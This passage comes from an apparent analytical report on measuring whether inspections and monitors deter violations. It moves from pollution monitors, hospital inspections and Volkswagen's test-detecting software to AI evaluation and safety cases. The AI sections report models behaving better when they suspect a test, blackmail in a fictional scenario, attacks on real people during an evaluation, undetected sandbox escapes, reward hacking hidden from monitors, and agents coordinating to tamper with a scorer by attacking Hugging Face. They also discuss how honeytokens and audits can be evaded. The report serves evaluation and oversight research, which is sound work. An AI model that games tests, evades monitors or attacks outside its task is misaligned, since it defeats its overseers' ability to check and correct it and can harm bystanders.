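The assumption is that nothing else affecting pollution follows a six-day cycle. Weekends can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on each day of the week in turn. There was no gap around sites that took measurements every day, or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. The gap also disappeared at 490 sites after they closed, even though the six-day calendar continued.

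Zou found that when a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it would have been running and hardly changed on the other five. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days without making up for it later. If they had been postponing pollution to the next day, closing the monitor should have made the air cleaner on the other five days.

Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning, such as a request to drive less, on a monitored day. At sites that took measurements every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 per cent and could be due to chance, so doubling the frequency from every sixth day may remove most of the problem. Zou considers random dates harder to arrange, because technicians have to collect and process the filters by hand, and a schedule drawn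 up for the year might leak to polluters.

### Hospitals during inspection week

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals and inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks at 1,984 hospitals with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. All were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

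Of patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.12 percentage points lower for those admitted during an inspection (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points lower (interval 0.03 to 0.74).

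The number of admissions, the patients' characteristics and the reasons for admission were similar during inspections and at other times, which suggests that hospitals were not admitting healthier patients while inspectors were in the building. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, 99.5 per cent of the resulting changes were smaller than the change seen with the actual dates.

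It is less clear what staff did differently. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that infections and other safety measures that inspectors look at didn't change significantly, and that the researchers suspect doctors and nurses were more alert. Hospitals may also have had more senior staff on the wards that week. Either way, Barnett told Fox News that an inspection measures "the capacity of the hospital to mobilize the troops" rather than its ordinary quality (*When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says*).

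### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how far emissions on the road can exceed those under inspection when the inspected party can identify every test. US regulators measure exhaust in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected this test and switched the car into a mode that met the legal limits. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted more than 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to court papers described by Automotive Fleet. Models with larger, 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times the limit, and the company later admitted that every such model sold in the US since 2009 had the software (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

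In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties (PBS, *Facing charges, Volkswagen agrees to pay $4.3 billion*), or about $7,000 for each of the roughly 600,000 cars involved. It also had to accept an independent compliance monitor for at least three years (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*).

A county has to persuade factories and drivers to change what they do for a day, which may be why its gap is only a few per cent. Volkswagen's software could respond to a test in moments, at almost no cost to the company. More laboratory tests would have produced more passes, so finding the problem required measuring the exhaust of a car that was being driven normally. AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, so their developers face the same difficulty as the car regulators did.

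### What the gap measures

In each of these cases, an inspector who recorded only observed behaviour would have had too favourable a picture. The difference between watched and unwatched behaviour shows how much people change what they do when they expect consequences. But certain conditions must hold for that difference to equal the number of violations prevented.

Suppose that a company's staff would commit 10 violations a week without any inspections, and that inspectors watch one week in two.

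| How staff respond | Watched week | Unwatched week | Gap | Prevented over both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They know the schedule and hold back when watched | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| They know the schedule and postpone violations | 4 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| They can't tell which weeks are watched, and hold back in both | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| They don't fear the inspectors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, the safeguard with the largest gap prevents nothing, and the most effective safeguard has no gap. An evaluator who finds a gap should check whether violations moved to unwatched times, as Zou did with the closed monitors. If there is no gap, the evaluator needs to know whether people can tell when they are being watched. If they can't, the evaluator can learn whether the safeguard works only from a change in the overall level of inspection, such as the one in Little Rock.

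### Whether the results carry over to AI developers

These studies are about banks, streets, air and hospitals, so applying them to AI companies takes judgement. The small number of leading developers is again an obstacle, since even the 15 beats in Kansas City were too few. But one company may have hundreds of teams and millions of agent runs, so evaluators should look for inspection lapses that affected only some of them.

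People also need to have experienced inspection before its absence can affect them. Thrift managers were used to supervisors who visited routinely and could press a board of directors to change course. Anthropic has likened its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, but the evaluators arrived only this autumn and their main sanction is publication. Withdrawing them now would probably change less than the resignations in Little Rock did. Withdrawal could have a larger effect if developers first saw evaluators' findings lead to fines or lost customers.

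Outcomes are harder to see in AI. A thrift had to file accounts every few months even if no examiner visited, and satellites pass over a county every day. But if an evaluator loses access to a developer's internal models, the best record of how the company uses them may end too. Researchers could study the lapse only if another source of data remained, such as chip usage logs held by a cloud provider.

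The size of the penalty also matters, though the evidence on this is mixed. Thrifts risked closure, and hospitals risked losing their accreditation. For AI developers, the European Union's fines could be serious, but California's are small for a large company. An evaluator should expect little effect when a weak sanction ends, and shouldn't treat that result as evidence about strong ones.

AI companies also change faster than thrifts did. Kandrac and Schlusche could compare thrifts over two years because the rules stayed the same and the business remained recognisable. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period, and each replacement changes what staff and agents can do. Comparisons over days or weeks are safer, although they will miss effects that take longer to build up. Like AI developers, the thrifts had just gained new and profitable ways to take risks that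 few of their managers understood.

### Natural experiments to look for

| Event | Comparison | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| A technical fault takes a monitor offline | Violations in a separate log, during the outage and just before and after | Nobody knew about the outage, or somebody caused it |
| A company installs a monitor in one office at a time | Offices that have the monitor and offices still waiting | Managers began with the riskiest office |
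| An evaluator's access ends or narrows on a date fixed long before | Projects the evaluator could inspect and projects it never could | The evaluator held the only record |
| Audits follow a published calendar | Audited and unaudited weeks | The calendar coincides with product releases |
| A law applies only above a certain revenue | Companies just above and just below the line | Companies stay below it on purpose, or there are too few |
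| A different regulator takes over | Companies that changed regulator and companies that didn't | The new regulator also changed the rules |

When the Office of Thrift Supervision was abolished, other agencies took over the supervision of thrifts. Granja and Leuz (2022) used this change to study how stricter supervision affects lending.

Outages are probably the most common opportunity to test deterrence, and the easiest to misread. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tested whether air monitors stop working when local governments forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. The paper examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. An evaluator at an AI company should check whether its monitors tend to fail during the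 most important training runs. If they do, that is a finding in itself, but the outages are not a fair test of deterrence.

The evaluator can find out who knew about an outage by looking for a notice on the company's status page or a message to staff, and can then compare teams that were notified with teams that weren't.

Detecting a change in rare violations takes a lot of data here too. Suppose agents break a rule in 1 per cent of monitored runs and 2 per cent of unmonitored ones. Even with a very large number of monitored runs, an evaluator would need about 1,500 runs during monitoring outages to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Those runs should come from many separate outages, because violations during the same outage may share a cause.

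If no accidental lapse is suitable for study, a company can create a small one by switching off one monitor for low-risk work and telling the staff involved. Kansas City's police agreed beforehand to suspend their experiment if crime rose noticeably in a beat without patrols, and they checked the figures every week. A company would need a similar stopping rule and a second log that stays on throughout.

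## When the party to be deterred is an AI model

An engineer who copies a model's weights risks losing their job and reputation, but it is less obvious what an AI model risks by breaking a rule. An instance of a model that runs for only an hour may have no future to protect. A developer who catches the model misbehaving will probably retrain it, but retraining changes a model's behaviour whether or not the threat of retraining ever influenced it. An evaluator therefore has to find out whether threats affect a model at all before asking how large they need to be.

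### What a model has to lose

*AI Agents Do Not Play Games. You Do* (Illingworth, 2026) argues that AI agents can't be deterred. Game theory assumes that every player has something at stake, and Illingworth contends that an AI agent has no preferences, no reputation and "no fear of getting it wrong".

Deterrence requires only that the model breaks the rule less often when it expects worse consequences. A researcher can observe this without settling whether the model feels fear or cares about anything. Training can produce this pattern. A model that developers have rewarded for passing tests may avoid anything it expects would make it fail, even if it is indifferent to being switched off afterwards.

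Deterrence is harder to separate from the other effects of training. Suppose a developer penalises every violation it detects during training, and violations fall from 10 to 2 per cent of runs. The model may have lost the tendency to break the rule, or it may still have it and hold back when it expects a check. To find out which, an evaluator can convince the trained model that nobody will check its work. If violations stay at 2 per cent, the low rate doesn't depend on the threat of a check. If they return to 10 per cent, the developer is relying on deterrence, and the safeguard will fail whenever the model concludes that the monitor is off.

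The evaluator can also keep the announced audit rate fixed and vary the consequence of failing. The evaluator might tell the model in one group of runs that failing an audit means its work is rejected, in another that it means retraining, and in a third that the auditors only collect statistics. If violations are equally rare in all three groups, the notice is probably working as a reminder of the rule, as the notices in Ghosh's coding experiment may have done. If violations are rarer when the model expects its work to be rejected, that suggests the model treats rejection as a loss.

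### Beliefs about whether a situation is real

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment is an early example of a model's behaviour varying with its beliefs. The researchers gave models access to a fictional company's email, where they could learn that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the scenario was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that the scenario was a test.

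The gap is large, but the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random. Details that made a run look real may also have made blackmail look more useful, or the model may have chosen an action first and then described the situation to fit it. A model that thinks it is being tested may also behave well because it recognises what the testers want, without expecting any penalty.

Newer models behave differently in some tests depending on whether anybody is monitoring them, according to a December report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises the findings. This sensitivity to monitoring is encouraging for an evaluator of deterrence, because monitoring could not deter a model that ignored it. It also means that the model's behaviour under test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

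### Models that suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, often by tempting it to misbehave and watching what it does.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the runs it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it takes 96 per cent of planted runs to be tests, the evaluator will measure a violation rate of 0.4 per cent. If it takes 20 per cent of its ordinary work to be tests, its true violation rate in that work is 8 per cent, twenty times as high. More planted runs of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but would not reveal the higher one, just as more laboratory tests would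 not have exposed Volkswagen's software.

This mainly affects tests of the model's own choices, and not the planted escalation cases in which the evaluator tells the model to misbehave.

A model may consider that a situation might be a test without believing it is one, and neither thought necessarily changes what the model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits. An investigator used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of which way those choices went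 or how much they changed the results.

The direction matters because suspicion could make a model safer. A model that always suspected a test, even in real work, might always behave well, like the staff in the earlier example who can't tell which weeks inspectors are watching. But a model may also conclude that nothing it does in a test can hurt anyone.

That seems to have contributed to an incident at UK AISI in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So the belief that a situation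 was a test could accompany worse behaviour, and the model's stated belief did not reliably predict what it would do. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. According to Claude Opus 4.6's safety documentation, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that test awareness affected the results.

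Evaluators can respond by manipulating the model's suspicion directly. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings, partly to use steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. Evaluators used steering on Mythos Preview. An evaluator could run the same scenario many times and use steering to reduce the model's awareness of testing in a random half of runs. If violations rose from 1 to 6 per cent, the original test would have understated them. Steering can also disturb other parts of a model's thinking, so a third group of runs should receive an equally strong but unrelated alteration.

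*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how well models can tell an evaluation from real use and how inclined they are to do so. Evaluators can use such measurements to choose scenarios that a model can't distinguish from its ordinary work. They can also use logs of that work, where the situations aren't staged. However, violations in the logs may be too rare or too well hidden to count.

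A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model suspects and how likely it thinks it is to be caught. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down could probably also estimate its chance of being caught by a monitor without mentioning it.

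The monitors may also be easier to evade. UK AISI asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. The tested version had its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

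### Penalties that changed what a model wrote

A fall in visible misconduct can look like deterrence when the model has only stopped describing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

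Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its answers. Someone who read only the reasoning might still have concluded that the penalty was working. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

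If the 26 per cent rise is a fair proxy for the growth in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, so silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In the earlier formula, R = d × V₁, violations (V₁) rose by about a quarter, but the share a reader could detect (d) fell so much that the number on record (R) dropped by a tenth.

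In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere.

None of this required a threat, because training made certain words less likely whether or not the model anticipated a penalty or intended to hide anything. An evaluator can guard against the mistake by counting violations from what the model did, such as the files it changed and the answers it submitted, and by keeping that count separate from any signal used in training.

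### A check that the agents expected and nobody ran

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents responding to an expected audit, and the audit made their behaviour worse. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a code as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and within hours worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks.

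The agents could have submitted those codes. But METR and Redwood Research, whose staff examined the transcripts, found that the agents believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code and disqualify any agent that had cheated. The agents had read the benchmark's published description, which calls for such a check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it.

Agents that had seen a code called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the evidence was permanently in their transcripts. They began looking for ways to alter those transcripts or deceive the scorer, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Of about 1,200 agents that used the shared message board, about 700 joined the attack. Among the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

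The agents plainly took the expected penalty seriously, which suggests that expected consequences do affect models. The threat failed because the task was impossible, so an honest agent could expect no reward, and because an agent that already expected disqualification had nothing further to lose by committing a worse violation. Economists call this a problem of marginal deterrence. If theft and murder carry the same sentence, a thief has no legal reason to spare the witness. One agent used this argument to recruit another, telling it that because it was poisoned there would be no loss of score.

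The expected check may have deterred some agents that could solve their tasks honestly, because using the board would have put a good score at risk. METR noted that a small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set that no model had ever solved. Deterrence would produce this pattern, but agents with solvable tasks may also have been too busy to look for a way to cheat.

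Human oversight figured much less in the agents' reasoning. In the cases METR saw where agents wrote about altering transcripts, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until 19 July, about a week after activity on the board had died down.

Some agents also risked ruining their own chances of passing by running experiments to gain information for the others. The economist Joshua Gans found this especially worrying because the agents' known goals did not include helping a group. He wrote, "I don't think we have a theory that can explain it" (quoted in Weiß, *Joshua Gans über den HuggingFace-Incident*, 2026). A penalty on one agent will deter it less if it gives weight to what hundreds of others stand to gain.

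### Graber's threshold

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models the decision to join the attack. A mean field game models a large population in which each member responds to the overall behaviour of the others rather than to particular individuals. In this game, the agents already have an illegitimate answer. They can submit it and hope it is accepted, or attack to try to make it look legitimate.

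Attacking is worthwhile only if the agent thinks a check is likely enough. In simplified notation, the lowest belief at which anyone attacks is

T = η/(η + r)

η is the danger that agents see in attacking, measured as the rate at which they expect to be caught and stopped. Their reach, r, is how quickly an attacker could alter the record of how it got its answer. Graber divides reach into what one agent can do alone and what the whole group can do, and weights the group's part by how much each agent values the benefit to others. The formula gives the point at which attacks begin, but not how many agents will join.

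| Perceived danger, η | Reach, r | Belief in a check needed to start an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 0 | No belief short of certainty is enough |

In the basic inspection game, a higher expected audit rate makes people comply, but it can lead an AI agent to shift its misconduct from the task to the audit itself. An agent that is sure nobody will check has no reason to tamper, because its answer will pass as it is. As its belief in a check rises, plain cheating becomes less promising and tampering becomes more attractive. In Graber's simulations, participation in the attack rose with the belief that a check would occur.

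Graber rejects reading this as advice to announce that nobody will check, because an evaluation that can't detect cheating is of little use. He prefers to reduce r by keeping the record where agents can't reach it. In the model, if neither one agent nor the group can alter the record, and attacking carries some perceived danger, no agent attacks unless it is certain of a check. Graber acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumption that agents attack only to change the record. An agent with another motive, such as stealing solutions, could still attack.

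Graber tested the model against METR's hour-by-hour data. The basic version predicted that 54 per cent of the agents on the board would join, close to the actual 57 per cent, and it got the time of the main surge right. But it couldn't reproduce the 32 hours before the surge, when a steady minority of about 22 per cent of the agents present were attacking. It also predicted that 309 agents would start in the busiest hour, when the actual number was 100. Overall it fitted the data less well than a simple S-shaped curve with no theory of motives.

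Later versions of the model did much better once Graber let agents differ in how strongly they believed in the check and added the times when agents discovered new ways into Hugging Face. The best versions matched five of six features of the record, and the usual failure was predicting too few attackers near the end. The model also can't explain the discoveries, which came from about a dozen agents who coordinated the rest. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs as probabilities, so the formula is more useful for showing the direction of an effect than for calculating a safe audit rate.

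An evaluator who announces a higher audit rate should check whether new kinds of violation appear, as well as whether the old ones become less common. Suppose that announcing more audits cuts cheating from 20 to 5 in every 1,000 runs, but attempts to alter the logs rise from 0 to 6. Total violations have fallen by almost half, yet the company may be worse off, because an altered log can hide any other violation. The evaluator should also count attempts to learn about the auditor and to contact other agents.

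Developers can also give agents partial credit for reporting that a task is impossible or that they have seen the answer. An agent that cheats instead then risks losing that credit. An evaluator can test whether this deters cheating by giving agents impossible tasks and comparing how often they cheat with and without the option to report. The experiment should also include solvable tasks, to check that the credit isn't so large that agents give up on difficult ones.

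### Decoy credentials

A honeytoken is a fake password or access key that alerts the defender when somebody uses it. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes combining honeytokens with checks built into the process that runs a model, to detect and stop agents that exceed their task or escape their sandbox. Honeytokens may also deter agents, because an agent that knows some keys are fake has a reason to be cautious with all of them.

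*Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) analyses how an intruder would respond to decoy keys. Suppose an intruder gains 10 from a genuine key and loses 40 from a decoy, the same payoffs as in the earlier inspection game. If it can't tell them apart, it will stop using keys once more than 20 per cent are decoys, which makes the genuine keys safer too.

A defender who mainly wants to catch intruders, rather than deter them, needs them to touch the decoys. That defender would prefer a share of decoys at which the intruder is just willing to take the risk. Gans shows that this is also the share at which the intruder gains most from checking whether a key is real. The table assumes that the check is perfect and raises no alarm.

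| Share of keys that are decoys | Average gain from using a key unchecked | Average gain with a free check | Most the intruder would pay to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 20% | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | 0, because it leaves the keys alone | 5 | 5 |

Such checks are realistic. Gans cites a 2018 study that identified 7,605 decoy computer systems across the internet by their technical features. He finds that if checking becomes easy enough, the defender may do better to stop using some decoys to catch intruders and concentrate decoys where they discourage attacks.

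He also finds that making decoys easier to check for can reduce the number that intruders trigger without reducing attacks on genuine resources. If a company's honeytoken alerts fall from 30 a month to 5, its agents may have been deterred, or they may only have learned to recognise the decoys. The evaluator therefore needs a separate count of how often agents misuse genuine credentials. To measure deterrence, the company could tell agents in a random half of runs that some keys are decoys, then compare that count between the two halves.

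Graber's model suggests that decoys have limits. A honeytoken that agents expect raises η, the danger they see in attacking, but doesn't change their reach. With a reach of 4, raising η from 1 to 4 lifts the threshold from 20 to 50 per cent, so agents who are 90 per cent sure of a check would still attack. Deterring them would require raising η to 36. Reducing their reach to 0.1 would also deter them, with no extra decoys. Decoys are still useful alongside protected logs, because in the model an unreachable record stops attacks only if agents see some danger in attacking.

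Decoys will also deter less if agents share what they learn, as they did on the message board. One agent could try a key, lose its own run and warn hundreds of others, so each would bear only a tiny part of the risk. A company can make sharing less useful by giving every agent different decoys and by pausing any agent that has been in contact with one that triggers an alert.

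## Combining the results into a judgement

An evaluator who has tested a monitor, a reporting line and an off switch still has to judge whether the safeguard as a whole deters anyone. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument divides its main claim into narrower claims until each can be supported directly by evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made.

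The AI safety case in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) depends partly on deterrence, that is, on whether evading an assistant's safeguards takes so much effort that amateur attackers give up. A red team measures how long it takes to get forbidden help, and experts estimate how long an amateur would be willing to spend. Because the experts' estimate is a judgement, the conclusion stays uncertain however carefully the red team works.

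The rest of this section uses one invented example. An AI developer forbids its team leads to continue a training run past a set size without a safety test. A monitor compares training logs with test records and sends alerts through the safety office to a duty director. The director can order a pause, which engineers carry out. The payoffs match the earlier inspection game: a team lead who breaks the rule gains 10 if the run continues and loses 40 if it stops. The chance of a pause therefore has to exceed 20 per cent to deter a violation.

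### Multiplying the links

The evaluator tests each link separately, with these results:

| Link | Test | Success rate | 95% interval | Lowest rate that keeps the chain at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitor flags 80 of 100 planted violations | 0.8 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Escalation | 56 of 80 planted alerts reach a director | 0.7 | 0.59 to 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Decision | Directors order a pause in 6 of 10 planted cases | 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.40 |
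| Execution | 45 of 50 stop commands work in time | 0.9 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.60 |

The chance that a violation leads to a pause is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30

This is above the threshold, and a team lead who skipped the test would lose about 5 on average. But suppose the planted cases all involved small runs, and directors would pause an expensive run only three times in ten. The product then falls to about 0.15, a team lead who skips the test gains about 2.4 on average, and the threat no longer deters. The interval for the decision link doesn't allow for this error, because it covers only sampling variation in the ten cases, not the difference between cheap and expensive runs.

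### Which link to test next

The last column of the table shows how far each rate could fall, with the others unchanged, before the whole chain dropped to 20 per cent. Only the decision link's interval extends below its value in that column, so that link should be tested next.

Uncertainty in the links also carries over to the product. Multiplying the four lower limits gives 0.10, and multiplying the four upper limits gives 0.54, but it's unlikely that all four estimates are wrong by that much in the same direction. A better method is to measure the distance from each estimate to its limit on a logarithmic scale, add the squares of the four distances and take the square root. This gives an interval of about 0.15 to 0.43, so the evaluator can't yet rule out a chain that is too weak to deter.

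If the evaluator planted 40 cases for directors instead of 10 and the directors paused 24 of them, the interval would narrow to about 0.21 to 0.39, just above the threshold. Planting 400 violations for the monitor instead of 100 would hardly change the interval.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest ranking doubts by how likely each is to prove correct, how much it would damage the main claim and how much work it would take to resolve. Thirty more cases for directors would take far more staff time than 300 more for an automated monitor, but the directors' cases would address the doubt that could reverse the conclusion.

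Barrett and colleagues also show how quickly confidence falls when a claim depends on several steps. Their example is the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack, revise its safety case and take the system offline within seven days. For illustration, they assumed 60, 90 and 80 per cent confidence in the three steps. Once they included doubts about the reasoning from the evidence to the claims, overall confidence was only 20 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, they would have needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of seven components.

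These figures describe how strongly somebody believes an argument, whereas the invented example uses success rates, but multiplication has the same effect on both. A chain that fails most of the time can still deter if the penalty is large enough compared with the gain, but it would be unacceptable if the developer relied on it to stop every violation.

### Failures that occur together

Multiplying the rates gives an exact result only if each rate describes cases that have already passed the earlier links. In the example, the evaluator used separate cases for each link, and the same conditions may weaken several links at once. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, revising the safety case and taking a system offline may all depend on the same staff and budget.

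Suppose that one week in five is a release week, when everybody is busy.

| | Detection | Escalation | Decision | Execution | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Release weeks | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Average over all weeks | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The true average chance of a pause is 32 per cent, slightly higher than the 30 per cent from multiplying the average rates. But a team lead who waits for a release week to skip a test faces only a 10 per cent chance, so the threat fails when skipping is probably most tempting.

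If the evaluator knew only the four average rates, and not how failures coincide, the chance that all four links work could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. It would be 0 if every case failed at exactly one link, and 0.6 if every case that the directors handled correctly also passed the other three. Following the same planted cases from detection to the stop order removes much of this uncertainty. The evaluator should also report release weeks separately.

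### From true risk to perceived risk

So far the calculation has used the true chance of a pause, but team leads act on the chance they expect. Suppose the company has 20 team leads. Eight put the chance of a pause at 35 per cent and the other twelve put it at 10 per cent. The average is 20 per cent, but the threat deters only the first eight. The evaluator should therefore report how many team leads put the chance above the threshold, as well as the average.

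People's estimates can be far from the true figures. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) used answers from 1,500 people in 54 urban US counties. After adjusting for one source of error in the answers, it still found that people's rankings of the certainty, severity and speed of punishment didn't match the official figures. Team leads have more reason than the public to know the true risk, but the evaluator should still ask them what they think it is.

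The company can publicise the chain's results if they are better than team leads expect. If they are worse, the company has to repair the chain before somebody discovers how weak it is.

### What a quiet record adds

Suppose the company has recorded no skipped safety tests in two years. We would expect 0.3 violations a year if the threat had no effect and 0.03 if it worked. If violations occur independently at rate r, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt). The chance of two years without a violation is therefore 94 per cent if the threat works and 55 per cent if it doesn't.

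An evaluator who started at 50 per cent should now believe that the threat works with probability

0.94 / (0.94 + 0.55) ≈ 63%

If the company would notice only half of all violations, two years with no observed violations are likely whether the control works (97 per cent) or not (74 per cent), so they raise the probability that it works only from 50 to about 57 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take nearly 11 such years if the company noticed every violation, and nearly 22 if it noticed half. If the company noticed every violation, one violation in two years would lower the probability from 50 to 15 per cent.

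Even these figures overstate the evidence that the threat works, because they ignore the possibility that nobody wants to skip the test. Suppose the evaluator gives equal weight to three explanations: the threat works, it has no effect on team leads who are tempted, or team leads aren't tempted and would commit only 0.03 violations a year even without the threat. Two quiet years then raise the probability that the threat works only from 33 to 39 per cent.

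The British government's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* describes a "hoop test", in which the absence of an expected outcome counts heavily against a theory but its presence adds little support. A record with few or no incidents is evidence of this kind, so it adds little support to the theory that a control deters. The annex advises evaluators to look for evidence that would appear only if a theory were true, or only if it were false. The World Bank similarly suggests asking what traces each link in a theory would have left.

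A deterred team lead might have written an early training plan with no safety test, then added a test the day after the company announced the monitor. Suppose the evaluator would find such a plan 20 per cent of the time if the threat worked and 2 per cent if it didn't. Finding one would raise the probability that the threat worked from 63 to about 94 per cent, and finding none would lower it to about 58. The evaluator should write down both estimates before searching, because it is easy to exaggerate the importance of a document after finding it.

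### Ranking the evidence

What Works Growth's *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)* ranks policy evaluations from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers simple comparisons without controls, level 3 requires before-and-after data and a comparison group, and level 5 is for randomised trials. What Works Growth uses only studies that could reach level 3 or above.

For a deterrent safeguard, the ranking also has to include evidence about whether the threat is real. The table lists evidence of deterrence from weakest to strongest.

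| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A written policy | Someone has defined a violation and a consequence | Whether anybody would act |
| A quiet record | Recorded violations are rare | Whether anyone was tempted or went unseen |
| An announced drill or equipment test | One link can work | Whether it works under normal conditions |
| Unannounced cases followed to a decision | How often the chain works | What potential violators believe |
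| Beliefs, together with plans that changed after the threat | The threat probably influenced particular people | How many violations it prevented |
| A lapse in inspection, with a comparison group | Violations changed when the threat did | Whether something else changed too |
| A randomised change in the threat | The effect of that change on violations | Other penalties, places and rare violations |

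This order applies only to the question of deterrence. An engineer who wants to know whether an off switch works should test the switch, even if the company has run good experiments on its staff. The quality of a study matters as well as its type. A randomised trial that relies on auditors to record violations may be less reliable than a natural experiment that measures them independently.

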